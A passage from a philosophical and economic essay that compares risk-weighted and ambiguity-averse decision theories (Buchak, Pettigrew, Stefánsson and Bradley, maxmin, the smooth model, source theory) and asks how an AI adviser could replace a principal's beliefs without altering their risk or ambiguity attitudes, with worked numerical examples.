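Richard Pettigrew folds r into the utilities in a way that keeps every preference REU allows. He thinks that the value a person gives an act should be their estimate of the utility it will produce, and that REU maximizers estimate badly. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, her reply to him, Buchak illustrates this criticism with two bets on the same coin toss, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. An expected utility maximizer values each bet at 50. Buchak's character Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p², values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected utility maximizer and 6,250 for Rhoda, whose estimates are therefore worse. Buchak responds that this is a flaw in a set of estimates and doesn't mean Rhoda will ever choose an act when another would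 have been better whatever happened.

Pettigrew's proposal lets Rhoda keep her preferences by changing what her utilities are about. He set it out in a 2014 draft, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, and published it the following year. It starts by rearranging the REU formula. Suppose an act can produce utility levels *u₁* to *uₖ*, from worst to best. For each level, define a multiplier

*sⱼ* = [r(P(*uⱼ* or better)) − r(P(better than *uⱼ*))] / P(*uⱼ*)

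The REU of the act is then

P(*u₁*) · *s₁* · *u₁* + … + P(*uₖ*) · *sₖ* · *uₖ*

Buchak's theory multiplies each probability by its *s* to get the weight on an ordinary outcome. Pettigrew multiplies the utility by *s* instead. The product *sⱼ* · *uⱼ* is then the utility of a redescribed outcome, which includes the act that led to it. The weights are now ordinary probabilities, so the person maximizes expected utility.

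For a coin flip between 100 and nothing, with r(p) = p² and linear utility, the multiplier for winning is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Winning 100 on the flip therefore has a redescribed utility of 50, while a sure 100 keeps its utility of 100. The flip is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, the same as under REU.

Pettigrew's explanation is that cautious people care how sure they were of getting an outcome. Someone who wins 100 on a coin flip knows they were lucky, and values it less than 100 they were certain to get. This explanation is less convincing for an act's worst outcome. If that outcome has a positive utility, a cautious person's multiplier raises it, which implies that they value a gamble's lowest prize more than the same prize as a gift. Pettigrew says this is because the gamble also gave them a chance of something better. But many people would feel worse about the prize for that reason.

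### Does redescription leave the theory with any content?

Buchak had already objected to redescription in general because it can make expected utility theory fit anything. If 100 from one act is a different outcome from 100 from another, each outcome belongs to only one act. The coin flip's price of 25 then fits a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 50 for winning, or a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 250. The person's other choices can't show which is right, because none of them includes this outcome. There would be no way to tell which belief the AI was replacing, and the AI could learn nothing from one choice about the next.

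Pettigrew avoids this problem by requiring every redescribed utility to be calculated, using the formula above, from the utility of a sure outcome and a single risk function r. Buchak's theorem then guarantees a unique set of probabilities once more, but the theory regains its content only by reintroducing r.

Buchak also argues that the redescribed utilities don't correspond to anything recognizable in a person's preferences. In her example, slightly simplified here, Rhoda faces a gamble with three prizes, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 from worst to best. Adding the same amount to every ordinary utility doesn't change what Rhoda prefers, so each row of the table describes the same preferences.

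| Ordinary utilities, worst prize to best | Redescribed utilities | Highest redescribed utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | Middle prize |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | Middle prize |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | Best prize |

In the first row, the best prize has the lowest redescribed utility. An AI couldn't find these utilities by asking Rhoda how good it would be to win each prize in this gamble, because even their order depends on where the scale starts. It would have to calculate them from her ordinary utilities and r.

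The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the philosopher John Broome's worry that redescription makes people have preferences about impossible objects. Expected utility theory usually assumes that a person can compare any outcome, received for certain, with any other, but nobody can receive "100 won by luck on a coin flip" for certain.

Defenders of redescription can fairly say that outcomes always include more than money. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that describing outcomes only by their material goods isn't correct by default. Pettigrew borrows an example from Bernard Williams, who thought that someone could reasonably regard a death as worse if they caused it. These are good reasons to let utilities depend on how an outcome came about. However, an AI can give the outcome "a death I caused" a utility that stays the same when the odds change, which it can't do with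 Pettigrew's utilities.

### What happens when the AI revises the odds

Suppose an AI has recorded the principal's redescribed utilities for the gamble, 50 for winning 100 and 0 for losing. It then finds that the chance of winning is 0.7, not 0.5. Using the recorded utilities, it values the gamble at 0.7 × 50 = 35. But a principal with r(p) = p² values it at 0.7² × 100 = 49, so the AI would wrongly tell them to take a sure 40.

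The table is out of date. At a chance of 0.7, the multiplier for winning is 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7, so the redescribed utility of winning is 70 and the gamble is worth 0.7 × 70 = 49, as it should be. The old table is also wrong if the AI lowers the chance to 0.3, because it gives 15 but the principal values the gamble at 9. In both cases, using the old table makes the AI respond too weakly to its evidence.

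The principal wants money as much as before. Their redescribed utility of winning has risen from 50 to 70 only because the AI's probability is one of its inputs. Substitution therefore gives the wrong answer here if the redescribed utilities are held fixed. The AI has to recalculate them from the ordinary utilities and r, both of which it needed from the principal before the folding.

Pettigrew wanted to show that people with REU preferences can satisfy expected utility theory, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if their utilities change with their beliefs. But such changes are a problem for the belief-value split, which needs values that stay the same when someone else supplies the beliefs.

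One possible repair is to include the probability in the description of the outcome, as in "winning 100 after having a 0.7 chance of it." The utility of that outcome can stay at 70, and the utility of "winning 100 after having a 0.5 chance of it" at 50. But the principal then needs a utility for every outcome at every probability. Someone also has to decide whether "a 0.7 chance" refers to the principal's opinion, the AI's opinion or a fact about the world.

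### Valuing chances themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley treat chances as facts about the world. They build on a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which people assign a desirability, V, to propositions of any kind. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of learning that one of them is true is

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / P(A or B)

where P is the person's own degree of belief. Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about objective chances, such as "the chance of winning $100 is 0.5." A lottery is then a set of such propositions, and a person can want a half chance of $100 in the same way that they want $50.

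Standard expected utility theory restricts these desires. It requires a condition called Linearity, which makes the desirability of a lottery the average of its prizes' desirabilities, weighted by their chances:

V(chances *x₁*, …, *xₙ* of prizes *X₁*, …, *Xₙ*) = *x₁* · V(*X₁*) + … + *xₙ* · V(*Xₙ*)

Stefánsson and Bradley prove in *How valuable are chances?* (2015) that Linearity follows from two other principles. The Principal Principle, in its usual form, requires people's confidence in an event to equal its known chance. Chance Neutrality requires them not to care what the chance of an event was once they know whether it happened. Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle as a requirement of rationality but reject Linearity, so they also have to reject Chance Neutrality as a requirement. They see Chance Neutrality as a claim about what people may value, not a rule of consistency.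 Someone may think it matters that a patient had a fair chance of getting a donated kidney, even if the kidney went to another patient.

In this theory, a principal can value money linearly and value a chance *x* of 100 at 100*x*². The numbers match those from the risk function *p*², but the curve now describes something the principal wants. If the AI learns that the chance is 0.7 and not 0.5, it raises the value from 25 to 49 without recalculating anything about the principal. So valuing chances directly avoids the difficulty with Pettigrew's utilities, and the two-part split works, as long as the AI knows the chance.

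The principal may have to supply many such curves. Stefánsson and Bradley see no reason why a person's attitude to chances of money should match their attitude to chances of health. A professional gambler who cares only about average winnings in the casino may be extremely careful with his health.

REU, by contrast, gives each person one r for everything, and Armendt questions whether rationality requires this. He compares a gamble whose bad outcome is like losing $100 with one whose bad outcome is like slow death by torture. The utilities already account for how much worse torture is, but he asks why it would be irrational to also be more cautious about the odds in the torture case. If such differences are reasonable, an AI can't measure a principal's risk attitude with small lotteries and then apply it to decisions about surgery.

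### When the AI doesn't know the chance

A probability of 0.7 from an AI is often a degree of belief rather than a known chance. Stefánsson and Bradley illustrate the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. A person may be equally confident of heads on either coin, but a bet on heads gives them a half chance of the prize with the fair coin and either a certainty of it or no chance at all with the other.

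For the principal whose curve is 100*x², a bet on the fair coin with a prize of 100 is worth 25. The same bet on the second coin is worth 50, the average of 100 and 0. Under REU, both bets are worth 25, because REU applies r to the principal's overall probability of winning.

The same thing happens when an AI reports a probability of 0.7 that a treatment will work, and the principal values success at 100 and failure at 0. The middle row of the table uses the two scenarios that an AI adviser had to combine before applying r in REU.

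| What the AI knows | Value if the principal values chances | Value under REU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of success is 0.7 | 49 | 49 |
| The chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 | 53 | 49 |
| The treatment always works in 70 percent of such patients and never in the rest | 70 | 49 |

An AI serving a principal who values chances therefore has to report how probable it finds each possible chance, not just the average. It also has to decide which of its uncertainties are about objective chances. This is fairly clear for coins and radioactive atoms, but much less clear for the outcome of a lawsuit.

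The principal in the table is cautious about known risks yet drawn to unknown ones, which is the opposite of what Ellsberg found. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this result by suggesting that most people value each increase in their chance of a prize less than the one before. A half chance of a prize is then worth more than half as much to them as the prize itself, so they prefer the fair coin. They can still be cautious in ordinary gambles because they also value additional money less and less.

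This makes a person's attitude harder to infer from the prices they put on gambles. In data from Kahneman and Tversky that Stefánsson and Bradley discuss, the median person found a half chance of $100 as good as a sure $36. If that person values money linearly, the half chance is worth 0.36 times as much as the full prize, and they should prefer to bet on the unknown coin. If they value money in proportion to its square root, the half chance is worth 0.6 times as much, and they should prefer the fair coin. The $36 price is consistent with both, so an AI would also have to ask the person which coin they would rather bet on.

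## Can an ambiguity-averse person's beliefs be told apart from their attitude?

Ordinary choices usually aren't enough to tell an ambiguity-averse person's beliefs apart from their attitude. Someone who offers little for a bet may think it will probably lose, or may have only a vague idea of its chances and dislike the vagueness. Several theories separate the two, but they need unusual kinds of evidence or further assumptions about the person. If the two aren't separated, an AI that replaces a principal's beliefs may also replace part of their attitude.

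### Capacities and sets of priors

The two standard theories of ambiguity aversion date from 1989. In Choquet expected utility, the economist David Schmeidler replaced probabilities with a capacity, ν, which gives every event a weight between 0 and 1. An event never weighs less than a smaller event it contains, and a certain event weighs 1, but the weights of separate events don't have to add up. If *x₁* is an act's worst outcome and *xₙ* its best, the act's value is

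V = u(*x₁*) + ν(*x₂* or better) · [u(*x₂*) − u(*x₁*)] + … + ν(*xₙ*) · [u(*xₙ*) − u(*xₙ₋₁*)]

This is the REU formula with ν in place of r(P), except that ν doesn't have to come from any probability function. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A principal might give red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 0.2 each, "black or yellow" 2/3 and "red or yellow" 0.53. If they value money linearly, a $100 bet on red is worth $33 to them and one on black $20, but one on "black or yellow" is worth $67 and one on "red or yellow" $53. Ellsberg reported these preferences, which no probabilities can produce.

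The other theory, maxmin expected utility, comes from Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler. It uses a set of priors, C, and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(*a*) = the minimum of EU(*a*) over all P in C

The preferences above also fit a maxmin principal who considers anywhere from 18 to 42 black balls possible. For a bet on black, the worst case is 18 black balls out of 90, so the bet is worth $20. For a bet on "red or yellow", the worst case is 42 black balls, which leaves 30 red and 18 yellow. That makes 48 winning balls out of 90, so the bet is worth $53.

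If an AI replaces the capacity or the set of priors with a single probability function, either theory becomes expected utility theory. The replacement removes the principal's aversion to ambiguity as well as their beliefs.

To avoid this, the AI has to know how much of the range from 18 to 42 comes from the principal's beliefs. The principal knows only that there are between 0 and 60 black balls. They may have narrowed the range because they think people rarely fill urns so lopsidedly, which is a belief. Or they may take every number from 0 to 60 seriously but not want to base their choices on the worst one, which is an attitude.

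### What the AI can learn from bets

The utilities are easier to recover. Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, study a broad family of theories that they call biseparable preferences. It includes Choquet and maxmin expected utility and the rank-dependent theories. All of them value a bet that pays *x* if an event A happens, and something worse, *y*, if it doesn't, at

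V = ρ(A) · u(*x*) + [1 − ρ(A)] · u(*y*)

Here ρ is a capacity that Ghirardato and Marinacci call the person's willingness to bet. If utility is linear in money, ρ(A) is the most the person would pay for a bet that pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. For a maxmin principal, ρ(A) is the lowest probability of A in their set of priors. A person's choices determine ρ completely and u up to a change of scale, given a continuity condition and at least one event whose outcome matters.

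An AI can therefore measure utilities without knowing which of these theories describes the principal. Suppose the principal finds "£200 if A, otherwise £50" exactly as good as "£260 if A, otherwise £10", and "£260 if A, otherwise £50" exactly as good as "£340 if A, otherwise £10". In both cases, a larger prize if A happens makes up for the same drop from £50 to £10 if it doesn't. Going from £200 to £260 must therefore add as much utility as going from £260 to £340, whatever ρ(A) is. Ghirardato and Marinacci use sequences of this kind in their proof.

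Ghirardato and Marinacci want to separate tastes from beliefs because tastes stay constant while beliefs change with new information, a reason that would also suit the belief-value split. But ρ isn't a pure belief. They note that it can include a person's attitude to known probabilities. If the principal with r(p) = p² knows a coin is fair, their ρ(heads) is 0.25. Ghirardato and Marinacci also point out that u and ρ don't always predict choices among options with three or more outcomes, such as an operation that could cure a patient, change nothing or do harm.

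*Ambiguity Made Precise*, a companion paper by Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), proposes a test for ambiguity. For an ambiguity-averse person, an event is unambiguous if their willingness to bet on it and their willingness to bet against it add up to 1. By this test, the fair coin is ambiguous for the principal with r(p) = p², whose willingness to bet is 0.25 on heads and 0.25 on tails, for a total of only 0.5. Ghirardato and Marinacci acknowledge this problem and suggest that some readers may prefer to call what they measure "chance aversion". They think that finding out why someone's price for a bet is low requires something external, such as a large supply of events that everyone agrees are unambiguous.

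### Three explanations of one price

Even a principal who treats known odds at face value can be hard to interpret. Suppose such a principal values money linearly and would pay 0.30 for a bet of 1 on A, and also 0.30 for a bet of 1 on not-A. They would pay 0.50 for the same bet on a fair coin, so they clearly dislike something about A. The alpha-maxmin rule allows for different degrees of dislike by averaging the worst and best cases:

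V(*a*) = α · (lowest EU of *a*) + (1 − α) · (highest EU of *a*)

With α = 1 this is maxmin, and with α = 0 the person considers only the best case. The price of a bet of 1 on A is α times the lowest probability of A plus (1 − α) times the highest. For example, priors from 0.2 to 0.8 with α = 5/6 give 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.30. The table shows two other combinations of priors and α that fit just as well. Its last column gives the value of this bet after an AI with better evidence reports that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.6 and the person adopts this range.

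| Principal's priors for A | α | Price of a bet on A, or on not-A | Value of the bet on A with the AI's range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5/6 | 0.30 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.530 |

A principal who is offered a sure 0.52 instead of the bet should take the sure amount if their priors ran from 0.3 to 0.7 or from 0.2 to 0.8, but should take the bet if they ran from 0 to 1. The wider the original range, the more of the low price comes from vague evidence, which the AI has improved, and the less comes from the principal's attitude, which stays the same.

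More bets on A wouldn't help the AI choose among the rows. Every option that depends only on whether A happens is a guaranteed amount plus a bet on A or on not-A, and each bet has the same price under all three explanations, whatever the stakes. Infinitely many other explanations also fit, because any range from 0.5 − *h* to 0.5 + *h* works if (2α − 1) · *h* = 0.2, which is possible for every *h* from 0.2 to 0.5.

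Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) similarly argue in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* that the set of priors in maxmin generally represents beliefs "intertwined with ambiguity attitude in an inseparable way". Suppose an economist wants to know how a worker's contract should change if the worker becomes more ambiguity averse but learns nothing new. The usual method is to enlarge the worker's set of priors, but a larger set could equally describe a worker who knows less.

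One way to separate beliefs from attitude is to assume that the set contains exactly the probabilities the person considers possible. Under maxmin, everyone then has the same, extreme attitude. Alpha-maxmin allows attitudes to vary, but Klibanoff and colleagues object that it still depends only on an option's best and worst expected utilities. If two options match on both, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is better under almost every other probability in the set.

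### Stating the evidence

The explanations in the table differ in what they assume the principal believed before the AI reported. The AI could avoid this problem by offering bets and stating the evidence for each. Giraud (2014), in *Second order beliefs models of choice under imprecise risk*, analyzes preferences over pairs of an act and a set of probabilities, where the set represents everything the person has been told. Giraud points out that someone with a larger set of priors may simply know less, even if they are less averse to ambiguity. A larger set shows more aversion only when the two people being compared have the same information.

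For example, an AI could describe an urn of 100 balls, at least 20 of which win and at least 20 of which lose. If the principal would pay at most 0.30 for a bet that pays 1 when a winning ball is drawn, and accepts the stated limits as their set of priors, then α is 5/6. With this α and the AI's range of 0.5 to 0.6, the bet on A is worth 0.517, so the principal should take the sure 0.52.

The principal might not use all of the stated range. Giraud describes a theory by Thibault Gajdos and colleagues in which people apply maxmin to only part of the set they have been given. A principal who shrinks every range to its middle two-thirds would replace 0.2 to 0.8 with 0.3 to 0.7, and then pay the lowest value, 0.30. The same principal would shrink the AI's range to between about 0.517 and 0.583, and again value the bet at 0.517. So for simple bets like these, the AI needs to know how the principal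 responds to a range that both of them can see, not whether the principal averages the extremes or ignores them.

That response might still depend on how wide the range is, where it lies and whether it describes an urn or an illness. An AI that measures α with urns assumes that the same α applies to its medical forecasts. Two further questions are how people respond to imprecise reports from experts and whether an AI should give a range at all.

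### Bets on which probability is right

Klibanoff and colleagues propose a model that keeps beliefs and attitude in separate functions. In their smooth ambiguity model, a person has a probability, μ, for each probability function that might be the right one. A curve, φ, describes their attitude to not knowing which it is. If the candidates are *P₁* to *Pₘ*, the value of an act is

V(*a*) = μ(*P₁*) · φ(EU of *a* under *P₁*) + … + μ(*Pₘ*) · φ(EU of *a* under *Pₘ*)

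If φ is a straight line, the person averages the candidate probabilities and maximizes expected utility. If φ flattens as it rises, they dislike ambiguity, just as a flattening utility curve makes an expected utility maximizer dislike risk. Maxmin is the limit as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

Klibanoff and colleagues mention a manager whose experts disagree about a venture. Suppose the venture pays 100 or nothing. One expert gives it a 10 percent chance of success, another gives it 90 percent, and the manager thinks each is equally likely to be right. The manager values money linearly, and φ is the square root. The venture's expected utility is 10 according to the first expert and 90 according to the second. The average of the square roots is (3.16 + 9.49) / 2 = 6.32, which is the square root of 40, so the venture is worth 40 to the manager. A bet with the same payoffs and a known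 50 percent chance of success would be worth 50.

Suppose an AI has studied the experts' records and puts the probability that the optimist is right at 75 percent. Replacing the manager's μ with the AI's and keeping φ gives 0.25 × 3.16 + 0.75 × 9.49 = 7.91, so the venture is worth 62.5. The average chance of success is now 70 percent, and the manager's ambiguity aversion lowers the value by 7.5. In substitution for an ambiguity-averse principal, the AI supplies μ and the principal supplies u and φ.

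To learn φ, the AI has to ask the manager about bets on which expert is right. If the manager is indifferent between winning 100 if one expert is right and winning 100 if the other is, μ is one half for each. If they value either bet at a sure 25 but a fair coin toss for the same prize at 50, the difference gives a point on φ. In this model, an ambiguity-averse person is more cautious about which probability is right than about known odds.

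These bets are hard to settle because even if the venture succeeds, the pessimist may have been right that it had only a 10 percent chance. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the bets can depend on any verifiable event that would let the manager determine which probability to use, such as the discovery that one expert was much better informed. Such events may exist for a business venture but are harder to find for a single patient's operation.

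Without these bets, the manager's beliefs can't be told apart from their attitude. The manager's price of 40 for the venture, and for a bet against it, would also fit someone who thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent and whose φ is a logarithm. Suppose an AI then reports that the chance is equally likely to be 40 or 90 percent. The venture is worth 62.5 to a manager with the square-root φ but 60 to one with the logarithmic φ, so the AI couldn't determine from those prices whether to recommend the venture or a sure 61.

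The model also assumes part of what is needed to separate beliefs from attitudes. One of its axioms, which Klibanoff and colleagues call "Separation of tastes and beliefs", requires a person's attitudes to known odds and to bets on which probability is right to stay the same as their information changes. If a person satisfies this axiom, an AI can change μ without changing φ, but the mathematics doesn't show that real people satisfy it.

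### Epstein's objection

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, argues that the model doesn't really separate beliefs from attitude. His thought experiment uses two urns. The first contains balls labeled *r*, *b* or *g*. A third of the balls are labeled *r*, but the principal doesn't know how the others divide. Someone draws a ball from this urn, and its label decides how they fill a second urn with three colored balls:

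| Label drawn | Red balls | Blue balls | Green balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *g* | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An ambiguity-averse principal should prefer betting on red to betting on blue, as in Ellsberg's urn. They should prefer betting on label *r* to betting on label *b* at least as strongly, because they know even less about the labels. But a bet on the label is a bet on which probabilities are right for the second urn. In the smooth model, people follow expected utility theory when they make such bets, so Epstein concludes that the model can't represent an Ellsberg pattern in bets on the labels.

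Epstein then gives the principal more information. There are 90 labeled balls, 30 of them *r*, and the principal learns that at least 20 are *b* and at least 20 are *g*. A bet on blue should now be worth more, because it is less ambiguous. But the principal still has no reason to favor *b* over *g*, so μ gives each label a third both before and after the news. If μ hasn't changed, only a change in φ can make the bet more valuable. This would be a serious problem for the split, because an AI that kept φ fixed would not value the bet more after the extra evidence.

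Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein's description of the possible states leaves something out. The principal doesn't know how many balls have each label, so μ should cover the possible mixtures of labels. They use a smaller urn with six labeled balls, two of them *r*. The other four can include from zero to four *b* balls, so the chance of drawing blue from the second urn ranges from 2/18 to 10/18. News that there is at least one *b* and at least one *g* rules out the two extreme mixtures, so μ changes and φ can stay the same.

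If the prize is 100, φ is the square root and the five mixtures are equally likely, a bet on blue is worth 31.2 before the news and 32.7 after it. A bet on red is worth 33.3 both times. Before the news, a bet on label *b* is worth 25.2 and a bet on label *r* is worth 33.3, so the principal is more averse to the ambiguity about the labels, as Epstein thought they should be.

Epstein had anticipated this kind of reply and objected that if the first urn exists only in the principal's mind, adding states to the description makes the model's assumption about such bets impossible to refute. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a model doesn't have to be fully testable in every setting. They also say the states should describe all the relevant information the person has, a rule that doesn't depend on the results. Giraud, who didn't help develop the model, finds that Epstein's paradox doesn't follow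 from the smooth formula alone, but slightly altered versions of the paradox do.

The reply deals with Epstein's two scenarios, but it leaves an AI with the difficult choice of which layers of its uncertainty to count as known risks, much as it had to choose for a principal who values chances for their own sake. If μ covers only the three labels, with a third each, the bet on blue is worth 21.6 to a principal with the square-root φ. If μ covers the five mixtures, the bet is worth 31.2 to the same principal, although the average chance of blue is still one in three. Offered a sure 25 instead, the principal should refuse the bet under the three-label description and accept it under the five-mixture one. The values differ because the three-label description treats the draw of a label as ambiguity, whereas the five-mixture description treats it as an ordinary risk once the mixture is known.

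### Comparing people who share the same evidence

Gul and Pesendorfer (2019), in *Calibrated Uncertainty*, separate beliefs from attitude by comparing people. In their example, the members of a committee choosing PhD students have read the same files and have admitted many students like some of the candidates. They agree that one candidate has a 60 percent chance of succeeding and another a 40 percent chance. A third candidate resembles nobody they have admitted before.

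Suppose every member would rather bet on the 60 percent candidate than on the unfamiliar one, and would rather bet on the unfamiliar one than on the 40 percent candidate. Then the unfamiliar candidate's range of probabilities lies between 40 and 60 percent. Members who dislike ambiguity would rather bet on someone with a known 50 percent chance than on the unfamiliar candidate, and members who like ambiguity prefer the opposite. An observer can therefore infer the members' shared perception from the bets they all agree on, and their attitudes from the bets they disagree on.

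The same method could settle the example of the 0.30 bets. Suppose a group of people have seen the same evidence about A, and all of them value bets with known odds at their expected payoff. If the most averse member would pay 0.20 for a bet that pays 1 if A occurs, and the least averse would pay 0.80, their shared range of probabilities for A is 0.2 to 0.8. If a principal in this group pays 0.30 for the bet, their α is 5/6.

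This method requires a group whose members all perceive the same uncertainty and have a full range of attitudes. Gul and Pesendorfer say this extra requirement is unavoidable if the aim is to separate a shared perception from individual attitudes. If nobody in the group likes ambiguity, for example, no offers will reach the top of the range, and the evidence will look more precise than it is. The method also fails if people have different information. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, a tax change may be ambiguous to most voters but not to tax experts. People who use an AI are probably more like these voters than like a committee, although those who have read the same detailed forecast may come closer to sharing a perception.

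Gul and Pesendorfer also show that one person's bets can be enough to tell beliefs apart from attitude if the person satisfies further axioms. The person finds each range of probabilities as good as some known probability, which Gul and Pesendorfer call the range's risk equivalent. For instance, someone might treat a range of 0.4 to 0.6 like a known 0.45. An AI could keep the person's risk equivalents and supply the range itself. Risk equivalents can describe more varied attitudes than a single α, because the person may be relaxed about narrow ranges and very averse to wide ones. But the AI would have to learn the person's response to every range it might report.

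### A separate curve for each source

Source theory uses a different kind of belief. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Source Theory*, whose final version appeared in 2025, suppose that a person has ordinary probabilities even for ambiguous events, but weights them differently depending on where the uncertainty comes from. A source is a group of related events, such as tomorrow's temperatures in one city or the movements of one stock index. For an event A from source S,

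willingness to bet on A = w_S(P_S(A))

where P_S is a probability function and w_S is a weighting function for that source. It works like Buchak's risk function r, except that the person can have a different one for every source. Someone who pays less for a bet on an urn with an unknown mix than for a bet on a fair coin can have a probability of one half for both, but a lower curve for the urn. Differences between sources can also go the other way. Baillon and colleagues cite experiments by Amos Tversky and Craig Fox in which basketball fans avoided ambiguous urns but preferred to bet on basketball games.

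Source theory also offers an explanation for why the principal pays 0.30 for a bet on A and the same for a bet on not-A. The equal prices imply that P_S(A) is 0.5, so w_S(0.5) is 0.3. Suppose that w_S(*p*) is about *p* to the power of 1.74 for all *p*, and that an AI reports a probability of 0.55. The bet on A is worth 0.35 if the principal treats the AI's forecast as belonging to the same source, and 0.55 if they treat it like a known chance. The 0.35 is far below the 0.50 to 0.53 that alpha-maxmin gave, because the curve stays the same even if the AI has better evidence than the principal did.

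The AI therefore needs to know how the principal weights probabilities that come from this AI. The principal may not yet have such a weighting when they first use the AI, and their earlier choices can't reveal it.

The theory also requires the person to be probabilistically sophisticated within each source. That rules out Ellsberg's three-color urn, which mixes a known number of red balls with an unknown number of black ones. A medical forecast that combines reliable statistics with an educated guess might fail this condition too. The measurements also require a source with events of every probability, which temperatures provide but a single yes-or-no diagnosis does not.

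P_S may not be a belief in the everyday sense either. Baillon and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the beliefs of the person's "Bayesian twin", who is neutral toward ambiguity but otherwise the same. They also say it may be only a mathematical device. This uncertainty matters less if the AI is going to replace P_S than if it has to explain to the principal where the two disagree.

Not everything in w_S is clearly an attitude, either. Baillon and colleagues distinguish aversion, which lowers the whole curve, from insensitivity, a weak response to differences in likelihood that also appears in risk functions. They interpret insensitivity as partly perceived ambiguity and partly a limit on how well people think about likelihoods, and they consider this limit irrelevant to how people ought to choose. If the perceived ambiguity reflects how vague the principal's old evidence was, an AI that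 preserves the entire curve may treat its own evidence as vaguer than it is.

### How well experiments separate the two

In *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011) introduced the experimental method that source theory later formalized. In *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017) found a simple way to measure people's beliefs without first measuring their attitudes. In December 2012, they asked 82 students in Rotterdam to bet on what the temperature would be there and in New York on the afternoon of January 15.

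The method is to find two events that a person is equally happy to bet on. For instance, a student might be indifferent between a bet that pays €50 if Rotterdam is colder than 3°C and one that pays €50 if it is warmer. As in Neth's test for a fair lottery, this indifference means that the student thinks the two events are equally likely, so 3°C is the median of their beliefs. Two more such comparisons show how spread out their beliefs are.

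The students' medians averaged 2.6°C for Rotterdam and 0.2°C for New York. When the researchers lowered the prize to €10, the averages changed by less than half a degree, about as much as when they repeated the original question. If the method measures beliefs and not the appeal of the prize, changing the prize should make little difference. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues report that the estimated beliefs were well calibrated, differed between the cities and closely matched those from slower, more sophisticated methods.

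The students' attitudes appeared when they compared bets with sure payments. Someone who values money linearly and weights outcomes by their probabilities should find a sure €25 as good as a bet that pays €50 if the temperature is above their median. But the average student wanted better odds, and found the two equally good only if the bet paid out at any temperature above −3.4°C in Rotterdam or −6.7°C in New York. These thresholds are about six and seven degrees below the medians.

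The experiment therefore separated beliefs from attitudes well, although the method assumes that each student has a single probability for every event. The attitude is harder to break down, because the gap of six or seven degrees could reflect a curved utility for money, caution about known odds, ambiguity aversion or some combination. *Measuring natural source dependence* warns that the usual scales for ambiguity attitudes often aren't independent of people's risk preferences.

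No single formula seems to fit everyone, either. Giraud cites a study of investment choices by David Ahn and colleagues, in which expected utility theory described about 60 percent of participants well. Most of the others were ambiguity averse in a way that the smooth model couldn't explain. An AI that assumed the smooth model for every user would therefore estimate a φ for some people whose choices no φ fits.

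An AI can remove the effect of attitudes to known risks by asking for a matching probability, which is the known chance of winning a prize that the principal finds as good as a bet that pays the same prize if A happens. The prize is the same in both bets, so its utility doesn't matter, and the principal compares the ambiguous event directly with a known risk. For the principal with r(p) = p², the matching probability of heads on a fair coin is 0.5, so the AI won't mistake their caution for ambiguity aversion. But for the principal who pays 0.30 for a bet on A and 0.30 for a bet on not-A, both matching probabilities are 0.30. All three alpha-maxmin explanations predict these answers, so the AI still can't tell whether the principal's priors ran from 0.3 to 0.7 or from 0 to 1.

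## Should the AI report one probability or a range, and what do the theorems on combining people allow?

An AI should report a range when its evidence doesn't settle on one probability. If it replaces the range with a single number, a principal who dislikes ambiguity can't take the ambiguity into account. The theorems on combining people's beliefs and values are mainly impossibility results, but they assume that everyone has a stake in the outcome, which an AI adviser need not have. Some theorems let beliefs and values come from different people, but they define belief so broadly that it includes the ambiguity attitude.

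### What a single probability leaves out

Suppose an AI's evidence puts a treatment's chance of success between 0.5 and 0.6, but the AI reports only the midpoint, 0.55. A principal who values success at 100 and failure at 0, and who takes known odds at face value, will value the treatment at 55 however much they dislike ambiguity, because the AI would give the same report for an urn with 55 winning balls out of 100. If the AI reports the range instead, a principal who considers only the worst case will value the treatment at 50 and prefer a sure 52, while one who doesn't mind ambiguity will still choose the treatment.

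Even when the AI reports a single number, the principal's ambiguity attitude can affect the choice if the principal doubts the AI. They may suspect that a reported 0.55 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, in which case a principal who judges options by their worst case would value the treatment at 40. But this range comes from the principal's impression of the AI, not from the AI's evidence. They would have to doubt a 0.55 based on a million patients as much as one based on twenty, because the two reports look the same. A principal who applies a single weighting curve to everything this AI forecasts, as source theory allows, would also be unable to treat the two reports differently.

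### How an attitude acts on a reported range

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, model a person who learns only that the true probability function lies somewhere in a set P. In ordinary maxmin expected utility, nothing connects the set of priors to the evidence. Here the person starts from P, selects a set S(P), and judges an act by its lowest expected utility over the selected set:

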